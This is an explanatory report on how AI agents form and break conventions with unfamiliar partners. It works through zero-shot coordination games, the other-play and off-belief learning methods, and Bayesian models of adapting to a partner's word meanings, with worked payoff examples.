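# Forming, breaking and renegotiating conventions between AI agents and unfamiliar partners

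## What a convention is and how researchers test for one

A convention is a regular way of solving a coordination problem that works because the parties expect it of each other, though another way would have worked too. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is using a particular word for a particular thing. Artificial agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves also form conventions, but these often fail with any other partner. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure in a very small game. One player, Alice, sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. The other player, Bob, cannot see the pet and has to guess which it is. The pair gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light bulb that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees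 the pet. Either player can end the game early and receive a point or less.

The researchers ran the training ten times, each time letting an agent learn both roles with a copy of itself. The agents learned to use the bulb and scored 10 with their own copies, but "on" came to mean dog in some runs and cat in the others. When the researchers paired the Alice from one run with the Bob from another, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10, even though the agents in the losing pairs played exactly as they had in training.

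If Alice cannot know which code Bob has learned, using the bulb yields 0 on average (+10 half the time, −10 the other half), while removing the barrier always yields 10 − 5 = 5. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, therefore treat removing the barrier as the best policy for partners who have not met. An agent trained with a copy of itself has no reason to learn this policy, because with a copy the bulb always yields more.

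### Lewis's account

The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* appeared in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform to R.
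3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Provided that all but one person at most conform to R, everyone wants the last person to conform as well.
5. There is some rival regularity, incompatible with R, of which the fourth condition would be equally true if people followed it instead.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

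Drivers in the United States keep right and expect others to do so. Their preferences agree because nobody wants a collision. A driver who keeps right also wants the oncoming driver to keep right. The fourth condition requires this preference, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody can do better by changing their own action alone. The fifth condition is met because the choice of side is arbitrary, and keeping left would work as well, as it does in Britain.

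Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of this definition, and Tyler Burge's objection matters for trained agents. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because the arbitrariness lies in the situation and nobody has to be aware of it. His view fits the bulb agents better than Lewis's wording does. Each agent's behaviour succeeds only if the partner plays the matching part, and the opposite code would have worked equally well, but neither agent needs to represent the other code or know anything about what its partner knows.

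Another criticism is that arbitrariness comes in degrees. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman tie it to how likely a solution is to emerge and then to persist. This seems right for games richer than the bulb game, because some conventions in those games score better than others or are easier to find by chance.

### Coordination games, focal points and signals

People face a coordination problem when they can match their actions to mutual benefit in more than one way. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. The game has two solutions, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. The actions don't have to be identical. For example, after a dropped phone call, one person should call back and the other should wait.

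People often solve such problems without talking, by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called the option that stands out a focal point. When he asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without arranging it beforehand, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In another informal experiment, three people each had to put the letters A, B and C in order, and won only if all three orders matched. "ABC" was the choice of 9 out of 12 people in the first role, 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. If one person were drawn at random from each role, all three would write "ABC" about 55% of the time, while random orders would match about 3% of the time. Later controlled experiments support his findings for games in which every solution pays the same. *Focal Points and Payoff Information*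 describes prominent labels as very effective in those games.

Focal points depend on a shared background. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Grand Central helps only people to whom the name already means something. An agent that has learned only from a game's rules and score has no such background, so nothing about an unlit bulb suggests a cat to it.

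The bulb game is a version of the signalling game, which Lewis also introduced. A sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks one of two acts. Each state has one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) lists the strategies for players who use the signals. The sender can use signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2 (S1), or the reverse (S2). The receiver can answer signal 1 with act 1 and signal 2 with act 2 (R1), or the reverse (R2). The payoffs are as follows.

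| | Receiver uses R1 | Receiver uses R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender uses S1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sender uses S2** | 0 | 1 |

This is the restaurant problem again. S1 with R1 always succeeds, and so does S2 with R2. Lewis called such pairs signalling systems. The two must be equally good because the signals have no meaning of their own. If any sender and receiver both swap the two signals in their rules, every state still leads to the same act, so the payoff stays the same. This swap turns one signalling system into the other. If only one player in a signalling system makes the swap, the pair gets every case wrong, as half the pairings in the bulb game did.

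Skyrms points out that in the mismatched pairs, an observer could still infer the state exactly from the signal, and the signal still fully determines the receiver's act. The signal carries the maximum possible information about both, but the act is always wrong. Checking that an agent's signals are informative therefore cannot show that a stranger could use them.

There are also poor solutions in which the sender sends the same signal whatever happens. The receiver can then only guess, and is right half the time if the two states are equally likely. Neither player gains by changing alone, since a new signal means nothing to a receiver who ignores signals. People seem to get past this easily when there are only two states and they are equally likely. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports that small groups quickly settled on what each signal meant in that case, but were less likely to do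 so with more states or unequal probabilities.

### Who shares a convention

Whether a convention helps with a new partner depends on who else has it. Partners' common ground is the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. Some of it comes from belonging to the same community and some from their own history together.

A private convention is one known only to agents that were trained together or have interacted. The bulb codes are private because each is confined to a single training run. A community-wide convention is one that strangers from the same community can use at their first meeting. In the card game Hanabi, for example, a community of competitive players publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to newcomers (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*).

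A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to view and name a thing. If two people sorting odd-shaped pictures begin to call one "the skater", they have agreed to see a skater in it for now, and either can propose something else. A pact is usually private too, but unlike a bulb agent's single code, which the agent uses with everyone, it is provisional and tied to a partner. A speaker who meets someone new therefore has a reason to go back to a fuller description.

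Papers use these words differently, which affects what counts as evidence. Fukushima and Puphal follow Lewis and stress regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour, where knowing that feature is enough for them to coordinate. It identifies conventions from the scores agents get when paired. By that definition, one adaptable agent can belong to several conventions, and some conventions can be much better than others. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for the parts of a strategy that depend on one another, and calls it only a convenient abstraction when applied to learned strategies. Some papers on conversation use "ad hoc convention" for what this report calls a conceptual pact. In this report, as stated at the start, a convention requires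 that the parties rely on each other's part in it and that an alternative could have worked, though not necessarily as well. For a trained agent, "expecting" a convention means only that its behaviour succeeds if the partner plays the matching part.

### The standard tests

Four tasks recur in this research. The first is the repeated reference game, in which a director and a matcher have the same set of pictures, often abstract shapes with no obvious names. The director describes a target and the matcher picks it out. The targets repeat across rounds, so researchers can track how a pair's wording becomes stable and usually gets shorter.

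Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order.

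Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to fully identify all 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If two players name a card's colour only when the card is playable, a partner who hears "green" also knows to play it. Hu and colleagues (2021) call the literal content grounded information because it is true whoever gives the hint, whereas the inference that the card is playable depends on the convention.

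Scores from different Hanabi papers are not always comparable. Under the published rules, a team that loses its last life scores zero, but many researchers count the cards played up to that point. Bard and colleagues found that the scoring method matters a good deal when the partners are strangers, because teams lose lives when players misread hints.

Researchers have simplified the video game Overcooked into a small grid kitchen. Two cooks fetch ingredients, put them in a pot, wait, plate the soup and deliver it, and they share the points. Conventions concern who does which job and who gives way in a narrow passage. The usual versions have no separate channel for messages, so a partner has to learn these conventions from the other cook's movements.

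Researchers use the naming game to study conventions in groups rather than pairs. In each round, members meet in random pairs and each chooses a name, scoring if the two names match. They typically learn what their partner chose but never see the group as a whole, so researchers can study how a convention spreads to everyone without anyone arranging it.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing it with partners it did not train with, often agents from other runs of the same method. In the best-known comparison of the two, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents by one method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but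 its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues recommend cross-play as an inexpensive substitute for tests with people, because agents that cannot cooperate with other runs of their own method are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else. That inference is sound, but success in cross-play does not show that agents can cooperate with other kinds of partners. Bard and colleagues found that one of their learning methods, Rainbow, produced nearly the same Hanabi strategy in every run, perhaps because the agent had almost no memory and so had few strategies available. Such agents can do well in cross-play with one another even if they cannot cooperate with a partner who plays differently.

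Researchers also can't tell from a fall in score which convention failed. Fukushima and Puphal use a more direct measure for Hanabi. They compute the exact chance that each play fails, given the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints, and compare it with how often plays actually fail. In a set of public human games, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicted. They attribute the difference to conventions, but acknowledge that a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards would also produce a difference.

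### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research problems have similar descriptions but different standards. In zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents must cooperate when they first meet, without having agreed on their strategies. Hu and colleagues (2020) ask what general learning method designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, should all adopt if they cannot agree in advance how their agents will behave in each situation. The partners may share the method, and each can assume that the other also prepared for a stranger. The next section gives the formal objectives.

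In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to work well with any competent partner it meets, including one whose designers never considered newcomers. A typical case is a robot joining an existing football team. The agent usually gets a chance to learn about its partners. For the card game Hanabi, Bard and colleagues propose letting an agent watch its future teammates play ten games together before it joins them for one.

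A method can therefore solve zero-shot coordination and still do badly at ad hoc teamwork. In the bulb game, two agents that both remove the barrier cooperate perfectly, but neither has learned to read anyone's signals. Playing with people is closer to ad hoc teamwork, because a person has not adopted the agent's learning method. Some human partners fit neither description well. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) objects that the usual formulation leaves out people who agree on conventions beforehand but never train together, as Hanabi players do, and extends it by giving agents a shared set of conventions in plain language. Partners can also settle on a convention during the encounter itself, which is called a test-time convention. Hu and colleagues (2021) note that people commonly do this during a game, and that their own method does not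 capture it.

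## Mathematical models of meeting a new partner

Whether an agent can work with a stranger depends largely on what its designers train it to maximise. Researchers usually model the games these agents play as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, in which several agents act in the same environment, each sees only part of it, and all receive the same score. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probability of each action, based on everything it has seen and done so far. One training run produces a joint policy, which contains a policy for each role in the game.

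### The self-play and cross-play objectives

Let A be the joint policy from one training run, with A₁ for the first role and A₂ for the second, and let B be the joint policy from another run. J(A₁, A₂) is the average score when A₁ and A₂ play together. Self-play training searches for the joint policy with the highest value of

J(A₁, A₂).

The cross-play score of two runs is the mean over the two ways of mixing them:

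XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

Researchers judge a training method by averaging this score over many pairs of independent runs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also describes a broader version, in which the partner was trained with a different learning algorithm. This test is harder, and most of the proofs in this section do not apply to it.

The self-play objective does not include B. Suppose that swapping some labels turns A into a different joint policy with the same score, as swapping "on" and "off" does with the bulb codes. Because the two policies score the same, the random starting point and the random events of training determine which one the agents learn. If a game has m equally good solutions of this kind and each is equally likely to emerge, two runs agree with probability 1/m. Their average cross-play score is 1/m times the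 score for a match plus (1 − 1/m) times the score for a mismatch.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two players each choose one of three actions simultaneously and both receive the score in the table.

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
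| **Player picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play leads both players to action 1 or both to action 2, for a score of 2. Agents from different runs choose the same action only half the time, so their average cross-play score is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Action 3 guarantees a score of 1 with any partner. Longer or better self-play training does not help, because it only makes each agent more certain to use the action its run happened to settle on.

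### The lever game

In the lever game of Hu and colleagues (2020), two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players share no names or positions for the levers, so they can tell the levers apart only by their rewards.

An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1, and it always scores 1 with its own copy. An agent from another training run has also settled on one of the nine, but their choices match only a ninth of the time, so their expected cross-play score is 1/9 × 1, or about 0.11. If both players pull the lever that pays 0.9, they always match and score 0.9. This is 0.1 less than a self-play agent scores with its own copy, but about 0.79 more than it can expect with an agent from another run.

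If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, two strangers could do no better than choose at random, for an average reward of 0.1. Lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 lets them average 0.9, because they can both choose the lever that differs. That lever would remain the better choice as long as its reward was above 1/9. Self-play never selects it, because an agent paired with a copy of itself can get a higher reward from any other lever.

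### Deriving other-play

Hu and colleagues built a training method called other-play on this idea. It uses relabellings of the game, where a relabelling φ renames the situations, actions and observations. A relabelling is a symmetry if the renamed game has the same chances of each event and the same scores as the original. In the lever game, the symmetries are the 9! = 362,880 ways of shuffling the nine levers with a reward of 1. In Hanabi, they are the 5! = 120 ways of permuting the colours. Permuting the ranks is not a symmetry, because players must build from 1 to 5 and the deck does not hold the same number of cards of every rank.

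A relabelling also changes a policy. If A₂ answers a lit bulb with "cat", then after a relabelling that swaps on and off, φ(A₂) answers an unlit bulb with "cat". Other-play looks for the joint policy with the highest value of

OP(A) = the average of J(A₁, φ(A₂)) over all symmetries φ.

The agent therefore trains for a partner that plays the matching strategy under labels it cannot predict. In the lever game, pulling one particular lever that pays 1 has an other-play value of 1/9, because only a ninth of the shuffles leave that lever in place. Every shuffle leaves the odd lever in place, so pulling it has an other-play value of 0.9.

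The bulb game (Cat and Dog in the research papers) has four symmetries: changing nothing, swapping on with off, swapping cat with dog, and making both swaps. A pair with a bulb code scores 10 if the symmetry φ changes nothing or makes both swaps, and −10 if it makes only one, for an average of 0. Removing the barrier scores 5 under all four symmetries, so other-play selects it.

Hu and colleagues justify the objective in two steps. If both players adopt the same relabelling, their score does not change, so J(A₁, φ(A₂)) equals J(ψ(A₁), ψ(φ(A₂))) for any symmetry ψ. And if φ runs through all the symmetries while ψ stays fixed, then φ followed by ψ also runs through all of them, once each. The average can therefore be rewritten as

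OP(A) = the average of J(ψ(A₁), χ(A₂)) over all pairs of symmetries ψ and χ.

In this form, each player draws its labels independently of the other. Two designers who train separately and share no labels are in the same position, so the other-play value predicts their score if both learn A up to a relabelling. Hu and colleagues conclude from this that other-play is a best response to a partner that uses other-play, and that no other learning rule would give the designers a higher score if both adopted it.

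In practice the program draws a fresh relabelling for each agent at the start of every training game. One Hanabi agent may then see cards as red that its partner sees as blue. A code in which "red" means "discard your first card" fails in most training games, so the agents do not learn it.

Designers who use other-play have to know the game's symmetries in advance. The method also removes only conventions that a relabelling can turn into one another. Two Hanabi teams could disagree about what naming a rank means, and permuting the colours during training would not reveal the disagreement.

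### Games in which other-play has several best answers

The optimality argument also holds only if the objective has a single best answer, up to relabelling. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that it may have more than one. Their counterexample has two players, two levers and two rounds. In each round the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled.

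In the first round nothing distinguishes the levers, so the players pull at random and average 0. If they pull different levers, they average 0 again in the second round, because neither lever and neither player stands out. If they pull the same lever, that lever now stands out, so both can repeat it or both can switch, and either plan earns 1 in the second round. Each plan is worth 0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 over the whole game, which is the best other-play can do.

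But when a player that repeats meets one that switches, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second. That pair averages 0 + ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5. If half the training runs produce each plan, the average across runs is 0, the same as pulling levers at random throughout. Other-play cannot prevent this, because a player that repeats still repeats after the levers are renamed.

Treutlein and colleagues formalise the idea of sharing no labels as a game between designers. Each designer receives the same task under randomly chosen labels, trains a joint policy with a learning algorithm, and keeps the policy for one role. These policies are then scored on what they earn together after everyone's labels have been matched up again. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that scores highest when all the designers use it. An algorithm that learns to repeat in some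 runs and to switch in others maximises the other-play objective in every run, but it is not an optimal solution to this problem. Treutlein and colleagues suspect the same fault in Hanabi, where agents trained with other-play had scored about 8 points less with each other than with copies of themselves.

Treutlein and colleagues propose a tie-breaking function, which gives every best other-play policy a number so that all designers can pick the highest-scoring one. Only one policy may score highest, and the function must pick equivalent policies whatever the labels. A designer could prefer the policy whose actions are more strongly correlated, which favours repeating. Their experiments used a less natural function, in which a neural network with random weights, generated from an agreed seed, converts game histories into numbers. To make the numbers independent of labels, the program first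 renames each element of a history by the order in which it appears. Each designer then trains up to 32 policies and keeps the one with the highest average. They prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function solves the label-free problem, and in two toy games their method came close to the best possible score.

Treutlein and colleagues are not satisfied with this solution, for a reason that seems decisive. Agreeing on a random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination is about partners who could not agree on one. A second game shows that the label-free problem is also flawed. It resembles the two-round game, but one player has an extra task in a third round, which makes the two players distinguishable. After a miss in the first round, the best other-play policies have one particular player switch and the other stay, but nothing in the game determines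 which of them should switch. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players choose at random again. No optimal solution to the label-free problem does that, because a choice agreed in advance scores higher.

They therefore propose a looser standard, under which designers may share the general idea of a learning algorithm but no seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested part of this standard by building 22 implementations of other-play that differed in details such as network design and learning schedule. Among the 11 that played competently, agents from different implementations did about as well together as agents from the same one (4.85 against 4.89 in a cooperative game called Yokai). This suggests that differences in code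 may matter little. But one team wrote all the variants and chose what to vary, so implementations from separate teams might differ more.

In some games, general principles for breaking ties give agents nothing to agree on, even when applied perfectly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes this point about scenes in which several possible referents remain interchangeable. Ruling out arbitrary choices does not tell the agents which referent to coordinate on, so the paper's method gives them a cue from the scene, their shared attention.

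### Wider symmetries, and training that never picks a side

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, keep the other-play objective but average over a larger set of transformations. These only have to turn the best self-play policies into other best self-play policies, whereas ordinary symmetries have to preserve the whole game. The definition applies to policies that still try every action occasionally and favour the better ones. Without that condition, a transformation could worsen an agent's behaviour in situations that the best policies never reach, without changing its score.

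A two-step game in which the players must match illustrates expected return symmetry. If both choose action 0, they receive 1 point immediately. If both choose action 1, they receive nothing at first but reach a state where they can collect the point later. Swapping the two actions is an expected return symmetry because both conventions earn the same total, though it is not an ordinary symmetry because the actions lead to different states. Separately trained pairs may settle on either convention, and an agent that trains against the swap has to prepare for both.

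Muglich and colleagues want the larger set of transformations to group together the different good policies a partner might have learned and leave out the bad ones. Other-play is just self-play if the set contains only the transformation that changes nothing. If the set included every possible transformation of policies, the agent would have to prepare for partners who play nonsense, and it would learn the best response to a random player.

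Agents can also learn these symmetries instead of relying on the designer to supply them. Each designer trains a batch of self-play policies, searches for transformations that keep their scores high, and runs other-play with those transformations. In Hanabi, the average cross-play score was 21.64 with the learned transformations, up from 8.61 with the 120 colour permutations.

The method does not solve the two-round game with two levers because it searches only one-to-one renamings of actions and observations, and none of these turns repeating into switching. With three levers, this difficulty disappears. Players who match in the first round repeat their choice, because the two unused levers are indistinguishable. Players who choose different levers both move to the third. If a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, their expected total over the two rounds is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The third lever lowers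 their chance of matching in the first round but gives them only one obvious choice after a miss.

Many training programs add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping actions random, so that the agent goes on exploring. Forkel and colleagues prove that for every game, if this bonus is large enough, an idealised version of the training always ends at the same joint policy, wherever it starts. That policy respects every symmetry of the game, though the training uses no list of them. Separate runs therefore produce identical agents, which score the same in cross-play as in self-play.

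The three-action game shows why. A strong bonus keeps both players choosing almost at random. Against a partner who picks each action a third of the time, action 1 earns (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, as does action 2, while action 3 earns 1. Action 3 therefore becomes the most likely choice for both players. After training, the designer removes the randomness by making each agent always take its most likely action, so both pick action 3. For this to work in this game, the bonus must exceed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

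The theorem guarantees that the agents will be compatible, but they may still play badly. In some games the required bonus is so large that the agents learn almost nothing except how to respond to random play. Forkel and colleagues give a toy game in which the resulting policy is provably worse than another policy that also respects the symmetries.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play changes the partner an agent trains with, while off-belief learning (Hu et al., 2021) changes what the agent infers from its partner's actions.

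In self-play an agent interprets an action by asking when its training partner would take it. If Alice lights the bulb only for cats, Bob learns that a lit bulb means a cat, and that gives Alice a reason to go on lighting it for cats. Each half of the code supports the other half, and the opposite code would support itself equally well. Off-belief learning breaks this circle by fixing one half in advance. The agent interprets every past action as though a given base policy, π₀, had produced it. It assumes that from now on everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action a after a history h is then

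Q(a | h) = the sum, over the hidden situations w that fit h, of P₀(w | h) × (the expected score from taking a in w and following π₁ afterwards),

where P₀(w | h) is the probability of w if everyone had played π₀ so far.

The usual base policy chooses actions at random, without regard to what the player privately knows, so its actions reveal nothing about hidden facts. The agent can still use grounded information, such as the literal content of a Hanabi hint. Hu and colleagues call the result an optimal grounded policy.

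They also prove that each base policy leads to exactly one learned policy, provided that the game has limited length and the agent gives equally good actions equal chances. Working backwards from the end of the game shows why. At the last decision, no future play remains and the base policy fixes the agent's beliefs, so the value of every action is determined. Those values determine how the agent acts there, which in turn determines the values at the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the start. The argument fails for self-play because beliefs at the last decision depend on the agents' policy for earlier decisions, which they are still learning.

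The bulb game is short enough to solve this way. Its full payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game | 1 |
| Alice uses the bulb and Bob ends the game | 0.5 |
| Alice uses the bulb and Bob guesses right | 10 |
| Alice uses the bulb and Bob guesses wrong | −10 |
| Alice removes the barrier and Bob names the pet he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Take a random base policy and start with Bob, who moves last.

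1. If Bob sees only the bulb, he treats its state as the result of a random choice. A cat and a dog remain equally likely. A guess is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, and ending the game is worth 0.5, so he ends it.
2. If Alice has removed the barrier, Bob sees the pet for himself and has no need to interpret her behaviour. He names it correctly.
3. Alice plans for Bob as he will really act. Using the bulb is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 5. She removes the barrier.

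Every run arrives at this solution, so two off-belief agents from different runs score 5 together.

Designers can repeat the procedure by using π₁ as the base policy for a second level, the second-level policy as the base for a third, and so on. Conventions can appear at these higher levels. Suppose that first-level Hanabi players mostly hint at playable cards, because the literal information is most useful there. A second-level player can then infer that a hinted card is probably playable. This convention follows from the first-level policy, not from random choices during training, so independent runs should find the same one. In the bulb game, the higher levels don't help. A first-level Alice has no more reason to light the bulb for a cat than for a dog, so a second-level Bob can't infer the animal from the bulb either, and the same holds at every later level.

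Hu and colleagues formulated off-belief learning for players who take turns, and it has a weakness when players move simultaneously. One can recast a simultaneous game by letting one player move first and hiding the move, but the second player then treats the hidden move as random. In the three-lever game, this makes every lever look equally good. Muglich and colleagues point out that off-belief learning fails there for this reason, while other-play finds the best plan. Neither method is better in general, because other-play needs symmetries that leave one best answer and off-belief learning needs some literal information for the players to use.

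### Learning one partner's meanings

The methods described so far produce a policy before the agent meets anyone. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) model what a person does while meeting a new partner in a reference game. The learner starts out unsure what its partner's words mean.

The learner's beliefs have two layers. For each partner k there is a lexicon L_k, which assigns a meaning to each word. Above the lexicons are the tendencies of the community, C, which cover both what people usually mean by each word and how much they vary. After a record D_k of exchanges with partner k, the learner updates both layers by Bayes' rule:

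P(L_k, C | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | L_k) × P(L_k | C) × P(C).

P(C) is what the learner believed about the community beforehand. P(L_k | C) is the chance that a member of such a community has this lexicon, and P(D_k | L_k) is the chance that a partner with this lexicon would have spoken and chosen as partner k did. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

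Statisticians call this arrangement partial pooling. Evidence about one partner changes the learner's expectations of others only as far as it suggests something about the community. With no pooling, the learner would start from nothing with each new partner, while with complete pooling it would treat all partners as the same person and apply everything it had learned to the next one.

The numbers in this example are invented. A word can mean picture X or picture Y, and each partner usually means one of them but slips 10% of the time. The learner considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for the share of the community that uses the word for X, so it starts with a 50% probability that any given partner usually means X. Partner 1 uses the word for X three times in a row. The odds that partner 1 usually means X are now 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

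But partner 1 is only one member of the community. If the learner knew for certain that partner 1 meant X, its estimate that the next person also does would be (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, and its small doubt about partner 1 hardly changes this. Hearing partner 1 use the word a hundred more times would not raise the estimate above 2/3, because it would give no new information about anyone else. Meeting more people would raise it: after three partners who each used the word for X three times, the estimate for a fourth is about (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%.

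| Belief that the word means X | Partner 1, after three uses | A new partner, after partner 1 | A new partner, after three such partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Partial pooling | 99.9% | 67% | 80% |
| Complete pooling | 99.9% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The difference matters most when the new partner disagrees. If partner 2 uses the word once, for Y, the learner with partial pooling becomes about 82% sure that partner 2 means Y. The learner with complete pooling treats this use as a slip and remains about 99% sure that the word means X. It would need three contrary uses to get back to 50%.

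Hawkins and colleagues use a richer model, in which speakers and listeners also reason about each other and longer utterances take more effort. The model explains why people describe things at length to a new partner. In one simulation, a speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning the other object. Using one word therefore carries a 45% risk of misleading the listener. If the speaker uses both, there is about a 20% chance (0.45²) that both mean the other object and about a 30% chance that both mean the target. Otherwise the words contradict each other, and the listener ignores them and guesses. The model penalises a false belief far more than a lack of information, so the longer utterance is worth the extra effort. After several successes, the speaker is confident enough to use one word.

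A long description resembles removing the barrier in the bulb game, because it takes extra effort but depends less on a code that the partner may not have. The Bayesian speaker uses long descriptions only until it has learned enough about the partner. With a new partner, it partly returns to longer descriptions, but its first description gets shorter with each further member of the same community. In simulated groups of four, only partial pooling produced both effects over a wide range of settings, and Hawkins and colleagues found both in an experiment with people.

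Chance still affects which convention emerges. Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs with two words, two objects and no initial preference for which word meant which object. If the listener guessed correctly on the first trial, both partners took the word the speaker happened to choose as evidence of its meaning and kept to it. Self-play settles arbitrary choices in a similar way, but here both partners are present when the choice is made and can learn the result.

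Misunderstandings are harder to handle because both partners are learning. After an error, the listener learns what the speaker meant by the word, while the speaker learns how the listener took it, so they may move towards opposite conclusions. Hawkins and colleagues give older evidence less weight, so that early errors do not obstruct later agreement. In their usual setting, each trial counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, so a trial ten rounds back keeps about a tenth of its original weight.

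### What the models assume about the partner

| Model | Who the partner is | At the first meeting | During the encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy from the same run | Uses the code from training | Responds as it learned to respond to the copy |
| Other-play | An agent with the same learning rule and unknown labels | Avoids choices that depend on labels | Can build on shared events, such as a matching lever |
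| Off-belief learning | An agent with the same base policy and level | Relies on literal information at the first level | Interprets past actions by a rule fixed beforehand |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | A member of a community whose word meanings vary | Hedges where meanings are uncertain | Revises its beliefs after each exchange |

Self-play treats the partner as certain to be a copy of the agent, which does no harm when that is true. The symmetry methods allow for uncertainty only about labels, so their guarantees no longer hold when the partner has learned in some other way. For example, Treutlein and colleagues note that the best response to a population of self-play agents in the lever game is to choose at random among the nine levers that give a reward of 1. Pulling the 0.9 lever would score 0 because none of those partners would pull it.

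Suppose that a share q of partners use other-play and that the rest pull one of the other nine levers at random. The 0.9 lever is then worth 0.9q on average and each other lever is worth (1 − q)/9, so the 0.9 lever is the better choice when q is above about 11%. This makes other-play's answer fairly robust in this game. But the actual share depends on the population, and Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that it is 100%.

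Off-belief learning requires the partners to agree on how to interpret past actions. A first-level agent interprets a Hanabi hint literally, even when its human partner is using a published convention to convey more. The uniqueness theorem guarantees that two such agents will interpret each other identically, but it gives no reason to expect that a person will interpret them the same way.

The theorems also apply to a game of fixed length, and the best answer can change with that length. Suppose the same Alice and Bob will play the bulb game n times. They could try the bulb in the first game, with an even chance that their codes match. If the codes match, they keep using the bulb and earn 10n. If not, they lose 10 and Alice removes the barrier in every later game, which gives −10 + 5(n − 1). The average of the two outcomes is 7.5n − 7.5, compared with 5n for removing the barrier every time.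 Trying the bulb first therefore breaks even when n = 3 and does better when n is larger. This gives an agent that can learn about its partner a reason to risk an early failure, which an agent preparing for a single game lacks. Training with other-play on the repeated game would find such a plan, but there could again be several equally good ways to respond to a failure.

The success of Hawkins and colleagues' learner depends on whether its initial beliefs allow for the partner's actual lexicon, whether the partner uses words cooperatively, and whether the learner finds out what the partner meant. They do not prove that it will succeed with every partner. In their simulations, both players learn in the same way and see the intended target and the listener's choice after every trial. The simulations do not cover partners who never adapt or who give no sign of having misunderstood.

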